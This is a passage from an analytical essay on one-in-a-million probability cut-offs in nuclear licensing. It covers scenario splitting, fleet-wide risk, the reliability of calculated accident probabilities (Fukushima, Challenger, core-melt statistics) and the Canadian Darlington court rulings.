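|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

The two cut-offs agree only at 1,000 deaths. The fixed one is stricter for smaller accidents and more lenient for larger ones. The accident with 100,000 deaths has a frequency of 0.5 in a million, which is low enough for the fixed cut-off but 50 times too high for the sloping one.

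Some people think a disaster that kills 1,000 is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and they could make the permitted frequency fall more steeply as the number of deaths rises. But if it fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit for 100,000 deaths would be one in ten trillion a year, and nobody could demonstrate that an accident is that rare.

Defenders of a fixed cut-off can reply that regulators consider severity when they choose it, as the NRC's commissioners did when they accepted a looser cut-off for stored fuel. But a cut-off set for a whole class of facilities is the same for a reactor in a desert and a reactor near Toronto. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies stop ignoring risks purely because their probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. He also argues that the right threshold for taking precautions must vary with the risk: a 0.01 per cent chance of a nuclear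 plant accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 per cent chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not.

A better reply is that a sloping line needs an estimate of the consequences, and screening was meant to avoid that estimate. But a crude estimate is often enough. The analyst can multiply the frequency by a deliberately pessimistic number of deaths, and stop if the result is still under the limit. This takes a minute for the accident that kills one worker. Only accidents that fail the crude test need a detailed study, and those are the ones most likely to be worth studying.

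### Ten scenarios at 0.9 in a million

A cut-off that applies to each scenario separately is easy to meet even when the total frequency is above it. Suppose a large release could happen in ten ways, each with a frequency of 0.9 in a million a year. All ten fall below a cut-off of one in a million a year, but their combined frequency is 9 in a million a year. Over 30 years, the chance of a large release is about 1 in 3,700.

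Smith shows that the problem is in the logic of cut-offs and arises even when nobody is trying to cheat. A man wants to drill into his wall to hang a painting. The drill has a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing blue asbestos and a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing brown asbestos, which is equally harmful. With a cut-off of 1 in 15,000, he may ignore both risks if he considers them separately. If he treats them as a single risk of releasing asbestos, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and he has to take it into account. Expected loss avoids this problem, because ten scenarios at 0.9 in a million add as much to the total as one scenario at 9 in a million with the same consequences.

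Smith explains why a rule requiring the most detailed description available would fail. If the man also distinguished the exact quantities of plaster, wood and concrete in the dust, he would have millions of possible outcomes. All of them, including the harmless ones, would fall below the cut-off, so he would have nothing left on which to base a decision. A reactor model with millions of accident sequences has the same weakness.

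Grouping accidents before applying the cut-off works better. The rules for Yucca Mountain group events by natural cause, which stops an analyst from splitting up earthquakes, but ten scenarios with ten different causes could still be ignored. Under grouping by consequence, the analyst would count them together if they all led to a large release. The regulator could also limit the combined frequency of everything left out. With a limit of one in a million, the analyst could leave out only one of the ten scenarios, because two would total 1.8 in a million.

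The philosopher Petra Kosonen has discussed a related repair, which a *Summary* of her work calls tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends, if their probabilities are tiny. Splitting an outcome makes no difference, because the pieces keep their place in the ranking. However, tail discounting would be a perverse licensing rule, because the worst accidents are at one end of the ranking and would be ignored first.

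Smith's own solution is to replace probability with abnormality. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a 20-minute bus ride takes longer because the bus broke down. Exposure to asbestos of either colour is as abnormal as exposure to the less abnormal of the two, so splitting the risk by colour does not make it ignorable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that the most abnormal cases may be the worst. An extreme level of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, is more abnormal and more dangerous than a moderate level. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to their objections and outlines ways to modify the theory. The theory still looks unsuited to licensing, because nearly every reactor accident calls for a special explanation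 and a regulator could therefore ignore accidents that are not rare.

### The world's reactors together

The 1.2 per cent chance of an accident among 400 reactors over 30 years assumes that each reactor can have only one kind of accident, at one in a million a year. With ten scenarios at 0.9 in a million each, the same fleet, roughly the size of the world's today, would have:

400 reactors × 30 years × 9 in a million = 0.108 expected releases

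If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−0.108), or about 10 per cent. Over 60 years, it is about 19 per cent. Even with this overall risk, every regulator in the world could correctly find that every scenario at every plant was below the cut-off.

Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, exposure to a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The chance of any death in the town is one in 1,000, which the town might ignore. If 5,000 such towns do the same, the expected number of deaths is five and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. Towns that apply the principle locally can therefore ignore a nearly certain death. To apply it to the whole population, a regulator would have to consider the long run and every other risk that people are likely to introduce. Nobody can do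 that, and trying would defeat Adler's potential reason for having a cut-off, which was to save effort.

Aven and Seif answered that the de minimis principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded to their defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

Another reply is that benefits accumulate as well. Four hundred plants produce about 400 times as much electricity as one. If each plant's benefits exceed its expected harm, so do the fleet's, and the growing total of expected harm is no reason to refuse the next licence. This reasoning is correct, but it depends on somebody having compared the benefits with the harm, which nobody does when every review leaves the accident out.

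A regulator can also work backwards from a limit for the whole fleet. To keep the chance of a large release anywhere in the world over 30 years to 1 per cent, the frequency for each reactor must be at most about 0.01 ÷ 12,000 reactor-years, or 0.8 in a million a year. A cut-off of one in a million is therefore roughly right for today's fleet if people accept that 1 per cent chance and the cut-off covers all routes to a large release combined. If it applies separately to each of ten scenarios, it allows a total of ten in a million, which is about 12 times too high. The target that the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested in 1973 avoided this problem because it covered all serious accidents at a reactor combined.

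Setting such a limit takes much less foresight than Lundgren and Stefánsson demand. If the fleet turns out to be twice as large as expected, the right cut-off is half as high, and the regulator can tighten it for new plants. But the difficulty they raise returns across industries, because a limit for reactors takes no account of dams or chemical works. No regulator licenses all the world's reactors either, so each country would have to decide what share of the total to allow itself.

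### Which cut-offs survive

The answer depends on what the cut-off counts and whether it changes with the harm.

| Form of cut-off | Does severity count? | Can division beat it? | Does it cover many plants and years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed frequency for each scenario | No | Yes | No |
| A fixed frequency for all large releases from a site together | Only in defining "large" | No | Only the reactors on that site |
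| The same, worked back from a limit for the fleet | Only in defining "large" | No | Yes, for the expected fleet and period |
| A frequency that falls as deaths rise, for all accidents at least that severe | Yes | No | Only if worked back from a limit for the fleet |

The first form takes the least work to apply but is by far the hardest to defend. A fleet-wide limit with a sloping line resolves all three objections, but requires a rough estimate of consequences for every group of accidents.

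A regulator that wants to keep a simple fixed probability can still use it to decide how closely to study an accident. Adler describes procedures that require a full analysis above a threshold and a simpler one below it, which saves work without ignoring the risk. In an environmental assessment, the simpler analysis could give a pessimistic estimate of the largest release, state how many people might have to leave, and list any cheap precautions. One estimate can cover all accidents that lead to a release of about the same size, so the analyst would not have to imagine every cause.

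## How far can calculated accident probabilities be trusted?

A cut-off is only as reliable as the estimates that analysts compare with it. When a risk assessment puts an accident's frequency at one in ten million a year, that figure depends on the assessment being right. It leaves out the chance of a serious mistake somewhere in a long calculation, which is usually far greater than one in ten million.

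### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The analyst reports P(X | A), the probability of the accident if the analysis is sound. The regulator wants P(X), the probability of the accident after allowing for mistakes in the analysis. Calculating P(X) also requires the probability that the analysis has a serious flaw and the probability of the accident if it does.

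Suppose the calculated figure is one in ten million a year, the chance of a serious flaw is 1 per cent, and a plant with a flawed analysis would have the accident at a rate of one in 1,000 a year:

0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The total probability is about one in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the calculated figure and ten times a cut-off of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis. Even if analysts refined the calculated figure to one in ten billion, the total would still be about one in 100,000. For a common accident, with a calculated figure of one in 100, the same allowance for error would hardly change the total.

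*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could produce a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure their analysis contains no mistake.

A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff have good reason to be careful, yet about 1 to 2 per cent of the drug doses they give are wrong.

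A longer argument is more likely to contain an error. Physicists calculated that another collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, had a less than two in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the calculated risk.

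That argument had a gap because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, so finding a flaw does not always mean that the danger was greater. But when a calculated probability is close to zero, the true probability can be much further above it than below it.

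Small probabilities can still be known under this formula. Lottery operators can rely on chances well below one in a million because someone designed the mechanism to produce them. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own reasoning could be wrong. If there were a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong, in which case the regulator should take the calculated figure at face value, the estimate for the accident above would still be 1.1 in a million a year (0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001).

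They recommend a second analysis that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two analyses each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are seriously flawed is 1 in 10,000. The total in the example then falls to about two in ten million. Reactor analysts would find this independence hard to achieve, because two teams are likely to use the same failure data and earthquake records.

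### Where the errors come from

An accident that no analyst has thought of adds nothing to the calculated total. Siu and colleagues describe two omissions that analysts later corrected. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear plants, gave only cursory treatment to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Around 1990, a French study showed that core damage could sometimes be about as frequent during shutdown as at full power, and American analysts began to study shutdowns too.

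Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 per cent of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010. The uncertainty range that analysts publish usually covers only uncertainty in their inputs, such as how often a pump fails. It rarely allows for a missing scenario or a wrong model, so even a wide range can be too narrow.

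Ignoring common causes, single events that disable several systems at once, produces larger errors. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 calculation in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year. The company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied the three probabilities (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a single event could disable all three once in 10,000 years, the true frequency would be about 100 times the calculated one.

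Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. Competent analysts today would not treat the generators as independent, but estimating how strongly their failures are linked is still difficult.

Human action is harder to model than equipment. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. *Hinkley Point C* (Becker, 2013) is a review of two reactors planned in England, commissioned by the Environment Agency Austria. It reports that Britain's nuclear regulator found the human-error figures for the design to be largely assumptions, unsupported by studies of the operators' tasks. The regulator also wanted better treatment of failures with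 a common cause, and fuller analyses of fire and flooding as the design developed. The probability calculation excluded sabotage and terrorist attacks.

The calculated frequency for that design was 0.71 in a million a year for core damage and 0.077 in a million a year for a large release. Some of the omissions may be minor. A French study of a similar reactor suggested that including ventilation failures would raise the core damage figure by 6 per cent, but the effect of omissions that nobody has studied is unknown. Becker and Mraz (2022) repeated much of this criticism in *NPP Sizewell C Environmental Impact Assessment* nine years later, when the same design was proposed for another English site.

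External hazards made up only about 11 per cent of the core damage figure at Hinkley Point. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) concluded from the record of past events that exogenous factors account for 95 per cent of the risk. The two percentages measure different things, since risk also depends on severity, but the contrast is a reason to examine closely how analysts estimate natural hazards.

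### Fukushima and the short record of tsunamis

Written records of earthquakes and tsunamis usually cover several hundred years, so analysts have to extrapolate far beyond them to estimate the height of a wave that comes once in a million years. At Fukushima, the estimates were wrong even for waves expected much more often than that.

In the 1960s, the plant's designers prepared for a 3.1-metre tsunami, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around Units 1 to 4, which include the three reactors that later melted down, was 10 metres above the sea.

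In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, the fault zone off the country's Pacific coast. Based on three such earthquakes in about 400 years, it estimated a 20 per cent chance of another somewhere along the trench within 30 years. For any particular stretch, the chance was about 6 per cent, or roughly one in 500 a year. TEPCO's estimates did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima, where there was no record of one.

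In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used the assumption to calculate that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further and did not order new defences. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant.

The managers argued that the warning was too uncertain to act on, and Japanese courts acquitted them of criminal negligence. The warning also described a far weaker earthquake than the one that occurred. But uncertainty was a poor reason to leave the scenario out. Even if only one in ten such earthquakes had flooded the plant, the frequency of flooding would have been about one in 5,000 a year, 200 times a cut-off of one in a million a year.

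A plant's owner can also prepare for a release without knowing what will cause it, since vents and evacuation plans are useful whether a tsunami or a fire starts the accident. *Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024) traced the largest release at Fukushima to the failure to vent the containment vessel of Unit 2. Ayoub and colleagues want nuclear safety to include measures that assume an accident may happen.

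### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a well-known example from outside the nuclear industry. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers said about one in 100, and managers said about one in 100,000.

*Challenger* was lost on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would have been one in 4,000. By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights, or about one in 68, had ended in disaster.

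NASA's analysts later reassessed the programme using modern methods and what they had learned from its failures. They estimated the risk at about one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. By these estimates, the managers had underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor of 10,000, and the engineers by a factor of ten.

The reconstruction is also a calculation and could be wrong. If each of the first 24 flights had carried a one in ten risk, the chance that all would return safely was only 8 per cent, so either NASA was lucky or the later figure is too pessimistic.

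*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that nobody had large statistical trials to use before *Challenger*, and that risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities from experts' judgment. The very small accident probability given by NASA's managers also came from this kind of judgment.

In a smaller example from aircraft certification, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, according to Raju. They did so twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the estimated rate.

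### Counting core melts

The world's reactors have run for long enough to test some calculated frequencies, but the test requires deciding which accidents to count. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that there is no authoritative, complete public record of accidents. Its reconstruction covers accidents on the international severity scale, which goes up to 7. In a sample of five random years, the chance of at least one accident was 67 per cent at level 4 or above and 14 per cent at level 7.

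Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten core melts in 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 1,450. An American industry calculation from 2008 implied one in 50,000. Raju lists eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012: two in France, one in East Germany, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five, which is still more than the one or so that a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years would predict.

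The choice of what to count matters a great deal. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that core damage would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years. For each count, the table gives the chance of at least that many accidents if the estimate were true of every reactor counted.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 15,247 | About 1 in 700,000 |
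| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,247 | 4 per cent |
| US water-cooled power reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 17 per cent |

Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own years of operation to the total. That is right for an average rate per reactor, but it overstates the statistical evidence because the calculation treats the three meltdowns as independent, even though one tsunami caused all three.

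The Reactor Safety Study examined American water-cooled reactors, so the last row is the fairest test of its central estimate, and the two are consistent. The study also gave an upper bound of three in 10,000, which would predict between four and five accidents worldwide. The record therefore rules out the central estimate for the world's reactors as a whole, but is much weaker evidence about the American ones. In 1978 the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's figures for overall accident risk as reliable.

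Raju also tests the figures for new designs, including the one planned for Hinkley Point, which has a calculated core damage frequency of 0.71 per million reactor-years. At that rate, 15,247 reactor-years should have produced about 0.01 accidents, but there were eight. Raju puts the probability that the true frequency is that low at about five in a trillion trillion, or about three in ten thousand trillion after allowing for reactors having become safer over time.

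These numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear. The second test is based on the assumption that accident rates have fallen at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. Under that assumption, today's rate must be at least about a twelfth of the historical average, whereas the new design's figure is less than 1/700 of it. The assumption therefore largely determines the result. The test shows that old reactors were less safe than the new designs are supposed to be, which few people would dispute, but it doesn't show how much safer the new ones are.

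### Old accidents and modern plants

Worldwide statistics put the frequency of core damage at between one in 10,000 and two in 1,000 per reactor-year, while recent calculations for American plants range from four in a million to one in 10,000. Siu and colleagues defend risk assessment mainly by arguing that the worldwide average ignores differences between reactors. Chernobyl's design differed greatly from an American reactor's, and owners have modified their plants after accidents and in response to risk assessments. Darlington's figures, for example, reflect improvements made after Fukushima.

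Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the accident rate had fallen, as it should have if safety has improved. Assuming a constant rate, they estimated it at 6.7 in 10,000 a year for 2011. When they allowed the rate to decline over time, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, close to the calculated figures. But a single accident can change the lower estimate a lot. Fukushima raised the constant-rate estimate by only 8 per cent but more than tripled the declining-rate one. Under the method they preferred, which gives more weight to recent years, it raised the estimated risk tenfold.

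Near misses provide more data. For each one, analysts estimate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. They add these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years of operation to estimate how often core damage occurs. If 100 near misses in 4,000 reactor-years each had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the estimated frequency would be 2.5 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

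Wheatley and colleagues used this method and found that the American frequency fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Their results support current calculated figures below one in 10,000, and perhaps as low as one in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and few external hazards. This is the best evidence that modern risk assessments are roughly right about core damage, but it is only partly independent of them because the analysts use the same kind of model to judge how close each near miss came to core damage. The method may also miss the rarest external events. The estimate for Japan, South Korea and India as a group was well above the American one because of events set off by earthquakes in Japan.

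Fewer small accidents do not guarantee fewer large ones. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the rate of nuclear events costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. Yet Fukushima caused nearly 60 per cent of the total damage from the 174 accidents in their data.

Critics and defenders agree more about what risk assessment does well. Siu and colleagues note that differences between two versions of a plant are less sensitive to many uncertainties than the totals are. Suppose a model gives a plant a core damage frequency of 20 in a million a year, and an extra pump would halve it. If the analysts have overlooked a flood that adds 50 in a million in either case, the true figures are 70 without the pump and 60 with it. The model's total is far too low, but its estimate of the reduction from the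 pump, 10 in a million, is correct. Becker, who rejects the calculated totals as absolute values, still considers the method valuable for finding weak points in a design.

This kind of comparison can still fail if the overlooked accident affects the options differently. For example, an analyst who leaves out floods will rate a pump in a basement as highly as one on a hill.

### What this means for one in a million

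A probability cut-off depends on the absolute value of the calculated probability, which is the least trustworthy part of the result. Siu and colleagues say that the uncertainties in calculated results span orders of magnitude. A regulator therefore has little basis for treating an accident with a calculated probability of 0.9 in a million differently from one at 1.1 in a million. In the Private Fuel Storage case, the licence depended on the probability being below one in a million, and the best estimate was 0.74 in a million.

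Operating experience cannot confirm very low accident probabilities. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an accident happens less than once in a million reactor-years, the industry would need about three million reactor-years without one. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 7,500 years to accumulate these, and the reactors would have to stay the same throughout. Testing software for very low failure rates presents the same problem. Experience can expose a large error much sooner. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculate that a fleet of 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years on average if the frequency were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and every 2,500 years if it were one in a million.

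At best, the evidence from near misses supports a core damage probability as low as about one in 100,000 a year. Analysts often assume that about one core damage accident in ten leads to a large release, which would put the probability of a large release at a very good plant at one in a million a year, equal to the cut-off. The record gives that assumption little support. Of the five reactors damaged at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, four released large amounts of radioactivity.

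A regulator can use the formula from Ord and colleagues to work out how much confidence it needs in a calculation. For a calculated release frequency of one in ten million, similar to Hinkley Point's, the table gives the highest chance of a serious flaw that would keep the total below one in a million.

| Release frequency if the analysis is flawed | Basis | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
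| 1 in 1,000 | The earlier example | 0.09 per cent |
| 1.3 in 10,000 | Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 0.7 per cent |
| 7 in 100,000 | Chernobyl alone, as the only large early release | 1.3 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | An assumed figure for a much safer modern plant | 9 per cent |

The earlier example is too pessimistic for reactors in general, because a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 15 large releases by 2012. With the historical rates, the regulator has to be about 99 per cent sure that the analysis has no serious flaw. That much confidence is hard to justify when the calculation covers thousands of accident sequences, some of them based on assumptions about human behaviour. The requirement in the last row is easier to meet, and using that row may be justified for a modern plant, since a strong containment building still works when the analyst has made a mistake.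 The case for safety then rests more on evidence about the building, which reviewers can inspect and test, than on the calculated probability of one in ten million.

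## Why did Canadian and English courts accept the exclusion of severe nuclear accidents?

The courts deferred to the officials who had excluded these accidents. Objectors eventually lost all three of the main cases, two about Darlington and one about Hinkley Point C, although one Canadian judge initially ruled for them. Two treaty committees later examined Hinkley Point and disagreed with the British government about its obligations to people abroad.

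The same four environmental groups, including Greenpeace Canada, brought both Darlington cases. One concerned a plan to build new reactors beside the four existing ones, and the other the refurbishment of the existing ones. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act of 1992 governed both cases. It required every assessment to consider both the effects of accidents that "may occur" in connection with a project and the cumulative effects "likely to result" from the project in combination with others. Much of the argument was about those two phrases.

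### New reactors beside old ones

Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a provincially owned electricity company, applied in 2006 for a licence to prepare the Darlington site for up to four new reactors. A three-member panel carried out the environmental assessment and considered the licence application. Ontario had not yet chosen a reactor design, so OPG assessed a composite plant that combined the most harmful value for each important feature among the designs under consideration. If the composite was acceptable, any of the real designs should be too.

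The panel's hearings opened on 21 March 2011, ten days after the tsunami struck Fukushima. OPG had not studied an accident affecting the new and existing reactors together, because it considered such scenarios hypothetical and very unlikely. It also took the federal guidance to mean that it should treat each accident separately. The panel disagreed with this reading and wrote that OPG should more appropriately have assessed a common-cause accident involving several reactors.

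But instead of sending OPG back to do the study, the panel recommended that the CNSC require it before construction, to find out whether the emergency plans needed to go further. It then concluded that the project was not likely to cause significant adverse environmental effects, provided OPG kept its commitments and the authorities followed the panel's 67 recommendations.

The federal cabinet approved the government's response in May 2012. The response accepted the "intent" of the recommendation about the common-cause accident, meaning that the government agreed with its spirit but might not do exactly what the panel had asked. The cabinet's approval allowed the CNSC to issue a licence in August for a site with up to eight reactors. When the cabinet gave that approval, nobody had yet estimated the effects of an accident involving all of them.

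### Justice Russell's ruling

The objectors alleged 25 deficiencies in the panel's report. In *Greenpeace Canada v. Attorney General of Canada* (Federal Court, May 2014), Justice Russell rejected most of them but upheld three, finding that the panel had not properly dealt with emissions of hazardous substances, the long-term management of spent fuel, or the common-cause accident.

Russell first had to decide which statutory phrase applied to an accident involving both the old and new plants. If it was a cumulative effect, the panel had to consider it only if it was "likely", which it plainly was not. If it was an accident connected with the project, the panel had to consider it if it "may occur". He chose the second category because nothing in the Act confined it to accidents that stayed within the new plant.

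The panel had found that somebody needed to analyse this accident. Russell held that the panel could not then postpone the analysis, because the Act made it part of the environmental assessment.

Russell thought the timing mattered because the cabinet would base its decision on the panel's report. He wrote that very improbable but possibly catastrophic accidents raised questions about "society's chosen level of protection against risk", which a specialised regulator could not easily answer with legitimacy. If OPG did the study after the cabinet decided, the regulator would have to answer them. He reasoned the same way about spent fuel. The assessment was the only time federal politicians would decide whether the project should create the waste, so they needed to know how much they were taking on trust.

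Russell accepted the panel's decision to leave another question to the licensing stage, which was whether radiation at the site boundary would exceed the legal limits in some accidents confined to the new reactors. The answer depended on the calculation method and on assumptions about how the air would disperse the release. The CNSC had published safety goals for new plants, and its staff said the CNSC would not let a reactor operate unless it met them. The cabinet could therefore know how much risk it was approving without knowing the design. The goals did not clearly cover an accident that spread across the old and new plants, so the cabinet did not have the same assurance about that risk.

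The government had also pointed to the CNSC's general review of the lessons of Fukushima. Russell answered that a general review could not replace a study of this site, though it should improve that study.

He returned the report to the panel on the three points and quashed the licence. The ruling had little practical effect because Ontario had already postponed the project indefinitely. Olszynski (2015), in *Environmental Assessment as Planning and Disclosure Tool*, still considered it a landmark because Russell had described environmental assessment as "evidence-based and democratically accountable". Olszynski thought this the most significant development in the field since a 1992 Supreme Court decision.

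### The appeal

OPG, the CNSC and the federal government all appealed. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Russell's ruling on the common-cause accident in *Ontario Power Generation Inc. v. Greenpeace Canada* (2015). Justice Rennie wrote the reasons on this point, and Justices Trudel and Ryer adopted them.

Rennie began by agreeing with much of Russell's principle. He wrote that a panel would make an error if it identified an environmental issue, put off considering its effects, and still concluded that the project was unlikely to have significant effects. An earlier case about a highway in West Vancouver had raised almost the same question. Objectors feared that the highway would expose nearby trees to wind damage. The federal government conceded that such a decision would be an error of law, but the government won because the reviewers had ample evidence about the damage to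 the trees and had left only the design of the remedy for later.

In Rennie's view, the Darlington panel had not made this error. It had considered the possibility of a common-cause accident and made recommendations about it. Such an accident was highly improbable, and its details depended on which of many hypothetical scenarios one chose. The Act covered accidents that "may" occur, but he did not think this required a study of every improbable one. The panel had studied other accidents, which gave it some evidence for recommending that emergency planners consider a larger one. It had the discretion to judge the probability and therefore to limit its study of the effects.

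This is hard to reconcile with Rennie's own warning. The panel had identified the accident, put off studying its effects, and found that the project was unlikely to do significant harm. The reviewers in West Vancouver had evidence about the damage in dispute, while the Darlington panel had evidence about different and mostly smaller accidents. Rennie was right that no panel can study every improbable accident, but Russell had asked for a study of only one, which the panel itself had singled out.

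Rennie's reliance on discretion is also open to question. He cited a case about which neighbouring projects an assessment should include, where the power to decide belonged to the "responsible authority", the department or agency whose approval a project needs. When a panel does the assessment, the Act gives the environment minister the power to set its scope. The panel could still decide how deeply to study the matters within that scope, but that is a narrower discretion than deciding what to leave out.

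The better defence of the panel is that it wanted the study for emergency planning, and planners can reasonably wait until they know which reactors they are planning for. But Russell cared about whether elected politicians would accept eight reactors on one site at all, and this defence does not address that question.

### "Some consideration"

The judges' disagreement about the hazardous emissions helps to explain why they accepted the deferral of the accident study. OPG had not given the quantities of many chemicals that the plant would use and discharge. The panel found that significant harm was unlikely and asked for an assessment to be done after Ontario chose a reactor.

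Rennie would have sent back the part of the report on routine chemical discharges. The panel had admitted that it lacked the information to assess their effects, told OPG to assess them later, and then concluded that they would not be serious. He called this contrary to a statute that required officials to assess effects before acting. Yet the panel had followed almost the same steps with the common-cause accident. The main difference was that a working plant is certain to discharge chemicals but will very probably never have such an accident. Rennie accepted the missing information about the accident because the accident was so unlikely.

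Trudel and Ryer saw no error in either part. They applied a test from two earlier cases, which required a panel to give some consideration to each factor that the Act said an assessment "shall" consider. A court would not intervene just because the panel could have done more or better work, so an objector had to show that the panel had given a factor no consideration at all.

The panel easily passed this test. It had looked at OPG's commitments, the controls regulators would apply later, and experience from other plants. The two judges thought the panel could not have insisted on figures nobody could supply before Ontario chose a reactor. They also found it reasonable to expect the government to follow up, since every later phase of the project needed further federal approval.

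The judges applied the test directly only to the emissions, but almost any written reason for leaving out an accident could meet it. The test protects the public much less from a panel that mentions a catastrophic accident without examining it further than from one that forgets about accidents altogether.

The appeal court dismissed both challenges, which restored the panel's report and the licence. Rennie also criticised the CNSC's role in court, writing that an independent regulator could explain its powers and the background but should not otherwise argue in support of the company it licensed. The criticism is relevant to deference, since judges defer to a regulator partly because they assume it is independent of the applicant.

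### The refurbishment and the one-in-a-million line

The refurbishment received the least rigorous of the four kinds of assessment under the Act. The CNSC and the federal fisheries department set the scope of the study themselves and decided whether significant harm was likely, so the question never went to the cabinet.

Greenpeace and others, pointing to Fukushima, objected that the CNSC's cut-off of one in a million a year left out the most severe accidents. The CNSC kept the cut-off but required OPG to explain why it had screened out any sequence of events that fell below the cut-off but was "sufficiently close" to it. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty in the probability estimates, although the instructions, as the judges quoted them, did not define "sufficiently close".

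OPG modelled accidents with internal and external causes, in one reactor or several. It found three types above the probability cut-off and reported that all the others were several orders of magnitude less frequent. The three types would release radioactivity in similar ways, so OPG calculated the consequences of only the most frequent, a malfunction in a single reactor, and used it as a proxy for the other two. It found no lasting effects on people. This method is sound if the three releases are in fact similar. When accidents differ in size, the most frequent is often the mildest, which would make it a poor proxy for the others.

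Justice Phelan of the Federal Court dismissed the objectors' challenge in November 2014, six months after Russell's ruling and before the appeal court had reversed it. Both judgments are titled *Greenpeace Canada v. Attorney General of Canada* (2014). Phelan held that the CNSC had considered the matter as the Act required, because it had stated a threshold and given a reason for it. He thought it unsustainable "in reality and law" to require officials to consider every possible accident.

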